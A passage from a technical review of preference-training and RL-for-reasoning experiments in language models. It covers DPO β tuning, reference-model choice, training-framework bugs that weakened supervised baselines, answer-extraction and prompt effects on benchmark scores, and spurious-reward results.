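| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | output degenerated |

Reducing the penalty generally raised the score up to a point, beyond which the score fell quickly. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters also did best with a penalty of 0.02, where its score rose from 4.82% to 5.89%, and its output degenerated at 0.001.

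A lighter penalty helps partly because a heavy one preserves the reference's mistakes. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. Training raised this to 49.5% with β = 0.1 and to 60.5% with β = 0.01. At 0.005 it reached 70.4%, but the win rate had already dropped, so ranking the pairs correctly does not guarantee good answers. With a small β, the probabilities of a few tokens changed enormously, some by a factor of about 22,000. The end-of-answer token lost the most probability, and answers grew longer. The KL penalty applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent an extreme change in one token.

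A shared β can therefore favour one starting model over another. At β = 0.01, DPO raises the Mistral model's score by 8.7 points and lowers Tulu's by 0.6. At β = 0.02, it raises Mistral's by 8.5 and Tulu's by 2.0. Testing both models only at β = 0.01 would therefore make DPO seem harmful to Tulu, even though it improves Tulu at 0.02.

β also needs to be tuned separately for each method, because it multiplies different quantities in different losses. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, the HyPO paper, tries values of 0.01 and 0.1 for DPO but 2 and 10 for SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens. Using the same value for both would make one of them perform badly.

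Tuning β also reversed a published ranking. Zephyr, a public model trained from the same Mistral SFT model with DPO at β = 0.1, scored 13.42%. ORPO scored 14.7% on the public leaderboard in what Liu and colleagues call a comparable setting, so it appeared to be 1.3 points better than DPO. But DPO with β = 0.01 scored 1.6 points higher than ORPO.

This second comparison is uneven too, because the team tuned β for DPO but used ORPO's published score. Gorbatovski and colleagues later added a β to ORPO and tuned every method after the same supervised stage, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. Many of the advantages earlier papers reported over DPO disappeared, and no method clearly beat it.

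### Stronger reference models

Liu and colleagues then kept the two starting models and replaced the reference with a stronger one. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which scores 20.55% on AlpacaEval 2, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scores 34.40%. For each combination they tried five values of β between 0.005 and 10. The best scores were:

| Starting model | Before DPO | Copy of the start as reference | Mistral-Instruct as reference | Llama-3-70B-Instruct as reference |
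|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B SFT | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

A stronger reference model did not always give a better result. The Mistral model did slightly worse with the stronger of the two references than with a copy of itself. Tulu never regained its original score with Mistral-Instruct as the reference, and its output degenerated at every β of 0.1 or less. When a stronger reference did help, the best β was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the reference was a copy of the starting model.

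The paper concludes that a stronger reference helps only when it is similar to the model being trained. The experiment showed that the same reference can help one model and harm another, but the team did not measure similarity. They suggest that shared ancestry, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data, may explain the difference. The two Mistral models are a close match, since the team describes them as descendants of one base model. The other successful pairing is much looser, because Llama-3-70B has ten times as many parameters as Tulu, comes from a later generation and divides text into different tokens. Using Llama-3-70B as the reference instead of a copy of Tulu raised the score by only 0.7 points, less than the sampling error of about one point at this score level. The evidence that similarity matters therefore comes largely from the two Mistral models.

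Even that improvement may have come largely from copying the instruct model's preferences rather than from the UltraFeedback labels. The trained Mistral model scored 20.25%, almost the same as its reference scored without any further training. With β = 10, where training does little except match the reference's margins, it still reached 18.74%. A run with randomly shuffled labels would help separate these two sources, because in theory the optimum is then the reference model itself. Without such a control, an instruct model used only as the reference can bring its developer's undisclosed preference training into an experiment that starts from a clean SFT model.

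Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *sDPO*, ran a similar test from two other SFT models built on Mistral-7B. They averaged scores over four tests in which a model chooses between ready-made answers:

| Reference model | Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 65.84 | 66.10 |
| Copy of the start | 68.87 | 68.41 |
| SOLAR-0-70B | 67.86 | 68.90 |
| Intel-7B-DPO, already preference-trained | 70.13 | 69.72 |

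The small preference-trained model was a better reference than the much larger one for both starting models. The team attributes this to the small model's earlier preference training, but the two references also differ in size, and the smaller one may have worked better because it was closer to the models being trained.

They also warn that a released model may already have been trained on the same preference pairs. One of their models had an average margin of −25 on UltraFeedback before training on it and +84 afterwards. If used as a reference, the trained model would set targets that reflect memorised examples. Outsiders cannot rule this out when a developer does not disclose the training data.

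### A reference trained on the same pairs

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains its own reference model. It first trains the starting model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO and freezes the result as the reference. It then returns to the original starting weights and runs DPO on the same pairs. The method needs only a second training run, with no outside model or extra data.

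The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every setting:

| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Pre-DPO with the DPO model as reference | SimPO | Pre-DPO with the SimPO model as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 6.1 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.0 | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 18.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
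| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.2 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run added an average of 3.0 points for the SFT models and 2.1 for the instruct models. On Arena-Hard, seven of the eight scores rose, and the score for Qwen's SFT model with a DPO reference fell by half a point.

The team attributes the gains to how the examples are weighted. With β = 0.05, a pair starts the second run with a weight of 0.88 if the first run raised its margin 40 above the starting model's, and 0.12 if the first run lowered it by 40. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs the model was able to learn in the first run, and less to pairs that are too difficult or conflict with the rest.

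The KL-penalised optimum provides a check on this explanation. Using the same preferences twice adds their rewards, so two rounds with weights β₁ and β₂ have the same optimum as one round with β₁β₂/(β₁ + β₂). The two rounds for the Llama SFT model used 0.005 and then 0.05, which is equivalent to one round at about 0.0045. This optimum is close to that of the first round alone, which suggests that the gain comes from the path of training, as the weighting account implies. But 0.005 was also the lowest β in the search for plain DPO and the best value for both SFT models, so a lower value might have improved the baseline.

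Extra computation does not seem to explain Pre-DPO's gains. Two passes of ordinary DPO reached 11.0% from the Llama SFT model, compared with 12.5% for Pre-DPO, and 35.2% from the instruct model, compared with 39.3%.

The team also split the preference data in half and trained a reference model on each half. Preference training on the first half gave a win rate of 13.9% with the reference trained on that same half and 12.9% with the other reference. On the second half, the corresponding win rates were 14.1% and 13.8%. These differences are too small to show that the reference should be trained on the same pairs used for preference training, but the results show no sign of the damage that Kim and colleagues feared.

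Liu and colleagues got a smaller gain from an earlier version of the idea, in which they used their best DPO model as the reference for a new run from the original Mistral SFT model. The score rose from 16.24% to 16.75% at β = 1.0 and fell at the other four values of β they tried. The same starting model had reached 20.25% with Mistral-Instruct as the reference, so most of Mistral-Instruct's advantage probably came from information that the UltraFeedback pairs do not contain.

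### References that are damaged or keep changing

The opposite worry is that a weak substitute might spoil training. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and the KL-penalised objective are equivalent only where Δ_ref is greater than minus the reward difference divided by β. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, 45.5% of their pairs fail this condition.

The condition identifies pairs on which the penalised optimum prefers the rejected response. It does not identify where the two methods diverge. With unlimited data and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO reaches that same optimum whether or not a pair meets the condition. With only one label per pair, DPO can keep widening the margin without limit, including on well-ordered pairs.

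One experiment fine-tuned the instruct model on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then used the damaged model for preference training on the rest. DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% on AlpacaEval 2, respectively. The paper's own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

This shows that their method copes better with a damaged model, but not that the reference caused DPO's low scores. The damaged model was also the starting model, and the amount of clean preference data shrank as the damage grew. The team had also switched to a new judge, and they don't report its score for DPO from the undamaged model. Starting from the original instruct model and using the damaged one only as the reference would isolate the reference's effect.

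Other methods, such as TR-DPO, regularly update the reference during training to follow the model being trained. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, TR-DPO beat DPO from all four starting models, by 2.3 points from Mistral's SFT model, 1.4 from Mistral-Instruct, 7.5 from Llama-3's SFT model and 5.8 from Llama-3-Instruct. The SimPO-trained reference improved the paper's own method from both Llama-3 starting models, adding 4.2 points from Llama-3-Instruct.

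*ATLAS* (2026) updates the reference in phases and tests each candidate on a random sample of recent data before adopting it. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges models between rounds of DPO because an unreliable reference could let training continue in a biased direction.

A more recent reference model does not always improve results. Kim and colleagues' stepwise method divides the preference data into parts and uses the model from each step as the starting point and reference for the next. It scored 74.31 when the easier dataset came first and 72.56 with a random division, compared with 72.67 for ordinary DPO. The newer reference therefore gave no benefit unless the data was ordered by difficulty.

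### Do reference-free methods solve the problem?

If a suitable reference is hard to find, one alternative is a method that doesn't use one. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting the reference from the DPO loss and retuning β. For the Mistral SFT model, the best score without a reference was 12.84%, compared with 16.25% for DPO, and the answers were about twice as long. This shows that the reference helped in this experiment, but it isn't evidence against SimPO or ORPO, which have other safeguards, such as averaging over tokens or an added supervised loss.

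Liu and colleagues also prove that the shortened loss corresponds to maximising the reward plus β times the entropy of the model's responses, a measure of how varied they are. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Removing the reference model gives the KL-penalised solution with a uniform reference, one that assigns every possible text the same probability. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that SimPO can be treated in a similar way. A uniform reference gives fluent English no higher probability than a random string of tokens, and the training pairs contain no random strings to learn from. In practice, the output stays fluent largely because the starting model already writes well and training stops early. The starting model therefore matters more when the reference is removed.

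*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reference model with a classifier that learns to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. The classifier's estimate sets the margin for each pair. Starting from a Mistral SFT model, the length-normalised version scored 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, between DPO (15.1%) and SimPO (21.8%). Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it scored 41.3%, again between DPO (39.0%) and SimPO (43.5%). The method needs no separate reference model, but it still needs an SFT or instruct model to start from, and the classifier begins as a copy of an existing language model.

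Three of these papers ran DPO and SimPO from both an SFT model and an instruct model of the same family. The table shows how many points higher each method finished from the instruct model:

| Experiment | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Mistral-7B | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| The same, Llama-3-8B | 16.6 | 15.3 |
| Jang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 10.3 | 11.0 |
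| Pan and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.4 | 17.0 |

The preference pairs also changed with the starting model, so the differences are not due to the starting model alone. SimPO, which has no reference model, still finished 11 to 21 points higher in the instruct setting. This advantage was smaller than DPO's in four of the five rows.

A reference-free method removes one source of error, because a poor substitute for the SFT model can no longer distort the loss through its probabilities. But the experiment still needs a starting point and a baseline, which the SFT model would also have provided. ORPO can start directly from a base model, although it did better after a separate supervised stage. Testing whether the preferences added more than imitation would still require training an SFT model for comparison.

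## Reruns that found the baseline was mismeasured or badly trained

A baseline can be unfair even if it shares the trained model's base model, task and data. The baseline's training may have gone wrong unnoticed, or the test may have failed to count many of its correct answers. Reruns from 2025 and 2026 found both problems in widely read results.

Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where a program checks each answer and nobody collects preferences. The lessons about training, tuning and prompts also apply to experiments with human preferences, because these need a supervised stage too and often use the same software for it. Errors in extracting the final answer matter only on benchmarks with one correct answer, such as GSM8K, because a judge that compares whole responses does not look for the answer in a fixed place. The results on random rewards are the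 least certain to apply, because they may depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm.

The reruns point to four faults, and each needs a different check:

| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The prompt or the answer extraction suits one model better | Test both models with several prompts, and score their saved outputs with a second extraction program |
| The baseline's training went wrong | Train the same baseline again with independent software |
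| One side got better settings | Give the baseline its own search over settings |
| The starting model already had the ability | Repeat the training with random rewards, on other model families, and test on problems newer than the model |

### An optimizer that received part of each batch

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, examined five methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning instead of running them one after the other. The papers that introduced these methods reported that mixing beat the usual sequence. The comparison appeared well matched because every method started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining, and trained on the same roughly 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

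The larger fault was in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use. A batch of examples often doesn't fit into a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each one (how the loss changes with each weight), then passes the sum of the gradients to the optimizer, which updates the weights. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can run the optimizer on the computer's main processor. After a faulty change in September 2024, this option copied only the first micro-batch's gradients to the main processor, so the optimizer never received the rest, although the graphics processor still added them up correctly. With eight micro-batches, each update would use only an eighth of the examples.

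The second bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework built on DeepSpeed, averaged the loss. Supervised training should average the loss over all response tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged each mini-batch separately and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 100 response tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1. The faulty code gives 1.5, because each token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The code came from pretraining, where all mini-batches contain the same number of tokens and the two calculations agree.

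Limozin and colleagues trained the supervised baseline with each combination of fixes. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge:

| Supervised training | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Loss weighting fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate implementation in verl | 53.8 |

Each score is the mean of three training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.9 points. The optimizer fix adds 5.1 points, far more than chance would explain. The loss fix adds less than a point, which is close to the variation between runs. The last row is the best evidence that no third bug remains, because verl, a different framework that does not use DeepSpeed, reaches almost the same score.

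The optimizer bug biased the comparison because it affected only the supervised baselines, which were trained in frameworks that use DeepSpeed, while the mixed methods ran entirely in verl. The loss bug may have worsened the results of some mixed methods too, because early versions of verl also had it until a fix in November 2025. When Limozin and colleagues reran two of these methods, LUFFY and ReLIFT, they corrected the loss there as well.

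They could not trace every baseline to the bugs. LUFFY's supervised baseline did use the faulty option, and Prefix-RFT took its baseline scores from LUFFY. ReLIFT used an affected framework but did not release its configuration, and HPT gives no details of its supervised training. The fifth method, SRFT, had a different problem with its settings.

### Corrected SFT against the mixed methods

With the supervised stage repaired, the ordinary sequence beat all five rivals on mathematics:

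| Method | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| ReLIFT, rerun | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| LUFFY, rerun | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |

On Qwen, corrected SFT alone scores higher than three of the five methods meant to improve on it. But the repaired sequence of SFT followed by reinforcement learning does not get the best score everywhere. On science and general-knowledge questions, it scores 59.9 to SRFT's 62.5, and SFT alone scores below every rival. Much of SFT's shortfall comes from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where it scored 24.6% and reinforcement learning raised the score to 40.6%.

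The scores for SRFT, HPT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, so the evaluations may differ. LUFFY's published mathematics average is 50.1, but the rerun reached only 46.3. That 3.8-point gap is as large as the repaired sequence's lead over SRFT. If the published evaluations give higher scores to the same model, the real lead is larger. If instead the rerun, which was a single run, fell short of what LUFFY can achieve, the published and rerun scores are hard to compare. The Llama result is much safer, since a difference in evaluation is unlikely to account for 22 points.

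The sequence also had a supervised stage before its 500 steps of reinforcement learning, while the competing methods had 500 steps in total. To test whether the extra training explained the result, Limozin and colleagues cut the reinforcement learning to 50 steps and raised its learning rate. The Qwen model still averaged 55.6 on mathematics, using about 55% as much computation as LUFFY and 41% as much as ReLIFT.

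The large gap on Llama fits the coverage argument, since Llama had seen much less mathematics in pretraining and rarely solved the problems without SFT. After SFT, it started reinforcement learning at about 60% of the available training reward, while LUFFY and ReLIFT started near zero and never passed 30%. Earlier researchers had also given Llama a simplified prompt because it could not follow the full one. Llama followed the full prompt without trouble once SFT was working, so the earlier failure was probably due to poor training rather than a limit of the model.

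The rerun refutes the published comparisons but does not show that mixing is useless. A mixed stage that started from a properly trained SFT model might still improve on it, but no paper in this group tested that.

The same danger applies to preference experiments, because the affected frameworks, including TRL and Llama-Factory, also run DPO. If the faulty option was active in the supervised stage but not in the DPO stage, DPO's gain over SFT will look too large. If it was active in both, both models are undertrained and the direction of the error is unclear. Readers can judge the risk from a published configuration, because the bug occurs only with a DeepSpeed version from September 2024 or later that lacks the fix, ZeRO stage 1 or 2 (two of the library's memory-saving modes), an optimizer on the CPU and more than one micro-batch per update. The original SimPO experiments predate the bug,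 so it cannot have affected their supervised models.

### Settings that suit one side

SRFT's supervised baseline was weak, although its code may have been sound. SRFT used a tenth of LUFFY's learning rate and batches twice as large. When Limozin and colleagues trained with those settings in verl, the baseline averaged 48.3. With LUFFY's settings in the same software, it averaged 53.8. The poor settings alone therefore lowered the average by 5.5 points, about as much as the two bugs did together.

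SRFT scores 55.9 on these benchmarks, 7.6 points above SFT with the weak settings and 2.1 above SFT with the better ones. Only a search over the baseline's own settings exposes this fault, because retraining the baseline in a second framework would repeat the same poor settings.

Tuning also includes choosing which saved checkpoint to keep. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared the checkpoints of 75 supervised runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints per run. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by a median of 3.5 points. Some of that gap is sampling noise, and some reflects checkpoints from early in training. But the gap is larger than many published differences between methods, so a team can report a gain even when two methods are equally good if it keeps the checkpoint of its own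 model that does best on the test questions and an arbitrary one for the baseline.

Across 60 mathematics runs, picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 held-out problems gained only 0.01 points over keeping the last one, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Picking by validation loss, which is common practice, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues found the same pattern in 12 new runs on common-sense questions. All these runs were short, at most 756 updates, so selection might help more in longer training with overfitting. For runs this short, keeping the last checkpoint for both the baseline and the method compared with it loses almost no accuracy and removes one way to favour a method.

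### Rerunning released reasoning models

In 2025 many teams released models trained with reinforcement learning from a public starting model, so baselines were available for comparison. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested the released models and their starting points on six mathematics benchmarks, using one software framework and one type of hardware. They used ten random seeds for the small benchmarks and three for the others, and chose sampling settings and prompts separately for each model.

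They first measured how much a score can change when the model stays the same. AIME'24, a popular benchmark, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. Its scores varied by up to 15 points between random seeds. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same test on different hardware changed them by up to 8.

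One group of models started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had made by supervised training on a larger model's solutions. This starting model is a true matched baseline for the group. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points over it on several benchmarks. In the rerun, they scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME'24, against 28.7% for the starting model, and showed no significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains across benchmarks for only one of the models trained from this baseline with reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME'24.

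Models that started from a base model did improve, but the size of the achievement depends on the comparison:

| Model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | AIME'24 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.3% | 20.7% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9% | 22.7% |
| LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% |
| Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% |
| Qwen's own instruct model | 82.9% | 15.7% |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reinforcement learning raises the base model's score by 12 to 15 points, but all three trained models still score below the instruct model that Qwen had already released. The team concludes that instruction tuning remains superior in most cases. Its table supports this on MATH-500 but not on AIME'24, where all three models beat the instruct model, two of them (LIMR and Oat-Zero) by 12 to 15 points. Even where the instruct model wins, this doesn't show that supervised training beats reinforcement learning,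 because developers often use both to make an instruct model.

### Random rewards and a disputed starting score

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on one set of problems and changed only the reward between runs. One run rewarded correct answers. Others rewarded answers that matched the most common answer among 64 earlier attempts, answers that matched a label known to be wrong, any answer in a LaTeX box, or responses at random, each with a 50% chance.

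Every version of the reward improved the model's MATH-500 score, which started at 49.4%. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points and random ones by 21.4. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued that popular reinforcement learning papers had reported starting scores that were too low. They compared the starting scores in seven papers with the model developers' own figures or with results from a standardised test. In most of the papers the reported starting score was well below the comparison figure, and in quite a few the score after training was below it too. They suspected poor prompts, unsuitable sampling settings and answer extraction that missed correct answers.

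For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the standardised score is the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured, 14.9 points above the start that Shao and colleagues used. The last two columns show how much of each gain would remain:

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
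| Known wrong answers | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The last column is only a lower estimate because it compares a trained model's score from one test with an untrained model's score from another, and the better test might have raised the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without retesting the trained models. They asked researchers to release trained weights and individual outputs so that others could retest the models. The two audits are not fully independent, because Prabhu worked on both and the essay relies on scores from the earlier audit.

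The random-reward team then tested prompts itself, and its findings support part of the criticism. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points, to 64.4%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team's follow-up, reported that meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points, more than any standard prompt the team tried, including the one from the *Sober Look* audit. That puts the untrained model at about 68.8%, two points below the model trained on random rewards. The team maintains that its findings hold across several prompts. A February 2026 revision of the random-reward paper still reports gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, so the team did not adopt the higher starting score.

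Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, traced much of the low start to the chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message and the model's answer begin. Qwen's base models had not trained on conversations in this layout, and their accuracy dropped sharply when the test used it. During reinforcement learning, the score mostly rose to what the base model already achieved without the template. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruct models did worse without their template. A test that gives a base model and an instruct model the same layout therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage. It is fairer to give each the layout that suits it and to report the scores from both.

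### Where the extraction program looks

A scoring program can also miss a correct answer because of where it appears in the output, as Li's gap between strict and flexible matching showed. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how large a gain this can create. The study used released base models, and the same models after reinforcement learning on mathematics, to answer multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics. It then scored the same outputs with several extraction programs from public code.

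When different programs scored the same outputs on 500 science questions, they gave different estimates of how much training had changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy. With two programs that read only the last LaTeX box, the gain was 30.6 points. It was 1.0 with a program that also reads letters in the text, and 9.8 with Lyu's own program, which accepts an answer stated in a box or in certain standard phrases. With a program that looks for a line beginning "Answer:", accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The base model usually wrote its choice in an ordinary sentence, while the model trained on mathematics had learned to put it in a box.

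Across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the public programs and 4.0 points when measured with Lyu's program. For the four pairs combined, 82% of the gain reported with the public programs was a change of format. That share was 77% when language models instead read a sample of the responses without being told which model had written them.

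The share varies widely between models. In a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%, because that base model already used the box when asked. Lyu chose the prompts and ran some programs on tests that the programs' makers do not use them for, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result.

Answer format probably does not explain the disputed starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500. On that benchmark and GSM8K, 96% to 97% of the outputs with a readable answer contained a box both before and after training, and the box-reading programs measured almost no extra gain. The prompt must have changed how well the Qwen model solved the problems or whether it finished them, not just where it wrote the answer.

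Lyu's data also cast doubt on one score in the *Sober Look* audit, where the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B solves 3.3% of MATH-500 and the instruct model built on it solves 57.5%. Lyu found that almost all of this base model's outputs ran until they reached the length limit. If the same thing happened in the audit, the 3.3% is a poor measure of the model's mathematical ability, and nearly any training that taught the model to stop would look like a large improvement.

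Rescoring saved outputs takes the least computing of the four checks, since it needs no new training and runs on an ordinary computer. It works only if researchers keep the baseline's outputs as well as their own model's.

### Ability already present in the starting model

Better prompts shrink the gain from random rewards but may not remove it. Researchers have offered three explanations for the remaining gain, and all three attribute it largely to the starting model.

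Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even under random rewards. Averaged across the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model had switched from plain language to code. The Llama models and the OLMo2 base model never wrote code. An OLMo2 model with supervised training wrote it in 98% of its answers but did worse with it. None of these models therefore had a useful habit to strengthen.

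Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training may move a token's probability, here to 20% above or below its old value. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can't reach because probabilities stop at 1, while a token at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and what the model already tended to do becomes more frequent. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although some runs improved by chance.

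Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a much simpler problem, a choice between two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option that started out more likely, but REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and supplies no useful signal about the answers.

Wu and colleagues instead blame leaked test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

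Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. They take this as proof that memorization explains the earlier gains. The leak is hard to dispute, but this conclusion is less secure, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than novelty, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The original experiments do give the conclusion some support. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, while on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, gains from the weak and false rewards ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

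The third explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models, which are therefore more likely to show a net improvement. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports a more controlled test. It trained two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion training tokens later, on identical saved responses with identical random rewards. The outcomes still differed. Because the data was identical, neither the quality of the responses nor luck in which ones were rewarded can explain the difference, so it must come from something in the starting weights.

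Whichever explanation is right, a gain from one starting model is weak evidence for a training method. The size of the gain also depends on whether training starts from a base or an instruct model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the gains were marginal compared with those from the base model.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with random rewards as a control. For DPO, the equivalent control is a run with shuffled preference labels. DPO has no clipping rule, so if the reference is a copy of the starting model, the score should stay close to the starting model's. If it rises anyway, the preferences cannot be the cause, and researchers have to subtract that rise from the gain with the real labels before attributing the rest to the preferences.

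## Comparisons of released models that lack the intermediate supervised version

Some studies of preference training don't train any models themselves. Researchers download a public base model and the instruct model built on it, give both the same prompts, and attribute the difference to preference training. This takes little compute and examines models that people use. But the developer has usually applied SFT, preference training and often further stages to the base model, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

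Let *M* be any measured property of a model, such as how varied its answers are. Then

$$M_{\text{final}}-M_{\text{base}}=(M_{\text{SFT}}-M_{\text{base}})+(M_{\text{pref}}-M_{\text{SFT}})+(M_{\text{final}}-M_{\text{pref}})$$

where "pref" is the model just after preference training. The middle bracket is the effect the researchers want. With only the base and final models they know the left-hand side, which is compatible with a middle bracket that is large, zero or negative.

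### Creativity and favourite words

In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version. In one test, each model wrote 100 continuations of a sentence about the head of a startup. Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most likely tokens at each step, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly. The base model's average entropy was significantly higher. In another test, the chat model's 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more scattered.

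The abstract describes these results as "unintended consequences of RLHF [reinforcement learning from human feedback] on the creativity of LLMs". But the chat model had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Mohammadi mentions only in a footnote about prompt formats. In both tests, the chat model also had to continue plain text without its chat template, so the unfamiliar format may account for part of the difference.

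Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, were more careful about the attribution. They gave Llama 3.2-3B and its instruct version the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and counted the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. The published increase of more than 8,000% is calculated from only one or two uses by the base model, but the instruct model used the word more than a hundred times, so the increase is not in doubt.

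They acknowledge that the two models also differ in instruction tuning, training for tool use and safety work. Since none of these is known to cause overuse of particular words, they call human feedback "the most plausible contributor to shifts in language output". This argument relies on a lack of evidence about the other differences. Supervised data often contains text by other assistants, and a model that imitates such text could pick up the words those assistants overuse before any preference training.

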